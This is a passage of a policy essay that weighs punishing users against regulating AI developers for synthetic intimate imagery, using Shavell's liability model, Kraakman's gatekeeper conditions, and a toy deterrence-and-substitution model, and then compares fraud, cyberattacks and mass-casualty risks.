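x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that the victim sues, and y is what the party owns, which is the most it can pay. If q is below 1 or y is below h, the party takes too little care.

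For the maker of a fake nude, both problems are extreme. Suppose the image does £50,000 of harm, he owns £5,000, and 3% of victims succeed in suing. His expected payment is 0.03 × £5,000, or £150. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) explains that courts can in principle correct for a low q by multiplying damages by 1/q, but here that would mean an award of £1.7 million against a man with £5,000. Shavell lists criminal liability among the answers to defendants who cannot pay, and prison can deter people without money, but it does not raise q. His model is about accidents, and some of these offenders intend the harm, so it is only a rough guide for users.

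Liability fits suppliers better because a company such as xAI can pay large damages and knows more about its own filters than any regulator does. But a victim often cannot tell which tool made an image, so many suits would never begin. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that people writing rules in advance cannot reliably foresee harms that appear only in use. It describes proposals under which courts would presume an AI system defective unless its developer proved otherwise. That would make suing easier only for a victim who knows which company to sue.

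In Shavell's model, a regulator setting rules in advance cannot see how much risk each party poses, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. This matters little when the parties pose similar risks. Nudification apps do, so a flat ban suits them. General image tools vary in risk, so a safeguard that is excessive for anatomy software may be too weak for an image-editing button beneath every photograph on a social network.

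Between the extremes, Shavell found that combining safety rules with liability works best, with a lower required standard than if rules were used alone. The standard makes the least careful firms take more care, and the fear of damages leads riskier firms to exceed it. For companies like xAI, this favours a modest set of required safeguards together with liability for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Courts would have to judge care fairly accurately, because firms that fear being wrongly found negligent take excessive precautions, which here means refusing to generate lawful images.

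For small offshore sites, liability adds almost nothing, so the best policy in the model is rules alone. But that conclusion rests on the assumption that everyone in the business obeys the rules, and an anonymous operator abroad can ignore a safety standard as easily as a lawsuit.

### When to make a gatekeeper responsible

Shavell's conditions suggest that punishing users afterwards will prevent too little misuse, but they do not establish who else should be responsible for preventing it. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) studied liability for people such as lawyers and accountants, who neither commit the misconduct nor are its main beneficiaries but may be able to stop it. A nudification business is closer to an accomplice than a gatekeeper because it makes its money from the abuse, so the case for banning it does not depend on this theory. The theory is relevant to general tools and open-weight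 models.

Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for holding gatekeepers liable. The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. Gatekeepers must lack enough reason of their own to prevent it. They must be able to prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". The law must be able to make them detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the cost to innocent third parties.

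Synthetic intimate imagery is serious, but it is unproven that practicable penalties cannot deter it. The other conditions depend on the company:

| Condition | General tool run by its supplier | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Too little reason to act unprompted | Partly met: bad publicity hurts, but xAI restricted Grok only after an outcry | Mostly met: the developer has no dealings with later users |
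| Able to prevent misuse reliably | On its own service, to a large extent | Only before release, and imperfectly |
| Able to detect misuse at reasonable cost | Yes for nudity, no for lack of consent | No, once people have downloaded it |
| Cost to innocent users | Moderate, if the law asks only for reasonable safeguards | Possibly large, if the law discourages publication |

Almost no proposal would meet a strict reading of the condition about reliable prevention, because a refused user can always look for another tool. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), which concerns corporate wrongdoing, offers a more workable test. It holds that gatekeeper liability is worth having only if, combined with direct liability, it deters more cost-effectively than the alternatives. Liability can pass that test even if gatekeepers stop only half the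 misuse, provided they do so at little cost.

Kraakman also distinguished between whistleblowers, who tell the authorities, bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who follow a client closely and steer what the client does. The bouncer seems the best model for image tools. A chaperone would have to watch everything a customer makes, whereas refusing to undress real people is a simple rule that can be applied without asking about anyone's motives.

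Copyright law went through a similar sequence. In 1997 the US Congress made it a crime to share copyrighted works over networks, even without seeking a profit. Zittrain observes that without more money or priority for enforcement, the new law did not bring copying back to its level before the networks existed. Copyright owners also sued intermediary companies, and in 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against one of them, the file-sharing company Grokster. By then, newer networks had no central company to sue, and the ruling made no practical difference to the spread of file-sharing software. Zittrain predicted that pressure would shift to software developers, who might have to make programs they could recall or alter after installation.

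Developers of open-weight models now face similar pressure. The precedent suggests that an offence achieves little without enforcement, and that gatekeepers may not always be there to take over.

### Combining offences and tool limits

A small model makes it easier to see which facts matter. Suppose people would make 1,000 images if there were no law at all. Offences deter a share d of them. Limits on tools block a share b of the attempts that remain, and the substitution rate is s. Then:

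images left = 1,000 × (1 − d) × [1 − b × (1 − s)]

If d is 10%, b is 60% and s is 50%, the limits prevent 30% of what the offences do not prevent, and the result is 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 630. All three rates are invented, and the table shows the effect of changing one at a time.

| Change | Offences alone | Tool limits alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 700 | 630 |
| Offences deter nobody | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
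| Offences deter 30% | 700 | 700 | 490 |
| Limits block only 20% | 900 | 900 | 810 |
| 10% of blocked attempts move elsewhere | 900 | 460 | 414 |
| 90% of blocked attempts move elsewhere | 900 | 940 | 846 |

Over these ranges, the substitution rate makes the most difference. Raising it from 10% to 90% doubles the number of images left when both laws apply. It also affects which law prevents more images, because tool limits prevent more than offences only when b × (1 − s) is greater than d. With the original figures, that means fewer than 83% of blocked attempts move elsewhere. If the offences deterred 30%, that threshold would drop to 50%.

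The substitution rate also affects how many lawful pictures are lost for each image the limits prevent. Suppose the limits wrongly refuse 5,000 lawful pictures. At a substitution rate of 50%, adding the limits to the offences prevents 270 images, so about 19 lawful pictures are lost for each one prevented. At 90%, it prevents only 54, and the ratio rises to about 93 to one. A legislator who would accept the limits at the lower substitution rate might well reject them at the higher one.

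Deterrence and blocking probably overlap, although the model treats them as independent. Casual users are the easiest to deter and the least likely to look for another tool. Suppose casual users account for half the images. The offences deter 20% of theirs and none of the committed users', and after a refusal 10% of casual attempts and 90% of committed ones move to another tool. The averages are the same as before, but 654 images remain instead of 630 because the two laws partly stop the same people.

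Punishing misuse and regulating developers could also strengthen each other. A user who has just been refused is about to decide whether to try another site, so that is a good time to warn him that he is asking for something illegal. If the warning cut the substitution rate from 50% to 30%, only 522 images would remain. This is a reasonable hope, because warnings deterred many men in Jeremy Prichard's experiments, but nobody has tested them on people whom an image tool has just refused. Trying it would cost very little, though it would only work where the law already makes the conduct an offence.

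### Fraud, cyberattacks and mass-casualty attacks

Other misuses of AI differ from deepfakes in ways that change whether the law should punish misuse or regulate developers, although people often treat deepfakes as a test case for AI law in general. The entries below are rough judgments.

| | Synthetic intimate imagery | Fraud | Cyberattacks | Mass-casualty attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People attempting it | Very many | Very many | Many | Very few |
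| Whether victims find out | Often not | Usually, once the money has gone | Usually, sometimes late | Always, but preparations stay hidden |
| Harm from one event | Grave for one person | From trivial to ruinous | From nuisance to national disruption | Catastrophic |
| Need for a frontier model | Low | Low | Low for routine attacks, higher for new kinds | Probably higher, for people without expertise |

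Fraud, which a16z uses as an example, is the best case for the firm's position. Victims normally discover the loss and have reason to report it, and payments leave a trail, even if it leads abroad. A fraudulent letter can be identical to an honest one, so a language model cannot refuse to write fraudulent letters without also refusing many honest ones. Image tools are easier to restrict because software can mostly apply a rule like "no nudes of real people". The White House likewise wants Congress to strengthen law enforcement against AI impersonation scams.

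Deterring even some fake nudes is worth a lot because each one prevented spares somebody, so a law does not have to stop them all to be worth passing. The same is true of fraud. If 100,000 frauds cost $1,000 each, deterring a fifth of them saves $20 million, and the country can live with the rest while it tries to do better. Unlike a fraud loss, though, the harm to the women the law fails to protect cannot be repaired with a refund.

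Cyberattacks fall in between. Targeting suppliers can be useful, as the closure of several attack-for-hire services showed. But network defenders need to find the same weaknesses as attackers, so refusing to help anyone find them would hurt both. Suppliers could instead limit their strongest capabilities to customers whose identity they have checked. This would be too burdensome for ordinary image editing but is reasonable for a smaller professional market.

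With mass-casualty attacks, partial deterrence leaves too much behind. Imagine ten people who would each attempt one, with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If the threat of punishment deters five of the ten, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 41%. Halving the expected number of attacks would be a major success against fraud, but the remaining risk here is still unacceptable. The five who remain are probably also the most determined, and some may expect to die trying. No court could make them compensate for the harm, and a conviction afterwards would come too late for anyone to learn much from it. If safeguards instead cut each person's chance of success from 10% to 1%, the risk from all ten would be under 10%, and from the remaining five about 5%.

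Whether safeguards can do that depends again on how easily people can switch to another model. If only a few companies' models give an untrained person real help, someone refused by one has few alternatives, and safeguards come much closer to meeting Kraakman's requirement of reliable prevention than they do for fake nudes. This lasts only until someone publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, so the duty would have to apply before release.

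This case for regulating developers rests on how bad a single event would be and how few suppliers there are. It would be just as strong if criminalisation deterred most makers of fake nudes, and continued offending on 4chan does not strengthen it. Supporters of regulating use already treat the gravest risks separately. The White House wants security agencies to assess what frontier models can do and to plan for the dangers with the models' developers. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* lists punishing harmful uses first, but also includes protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks and a national standard for model transparency.
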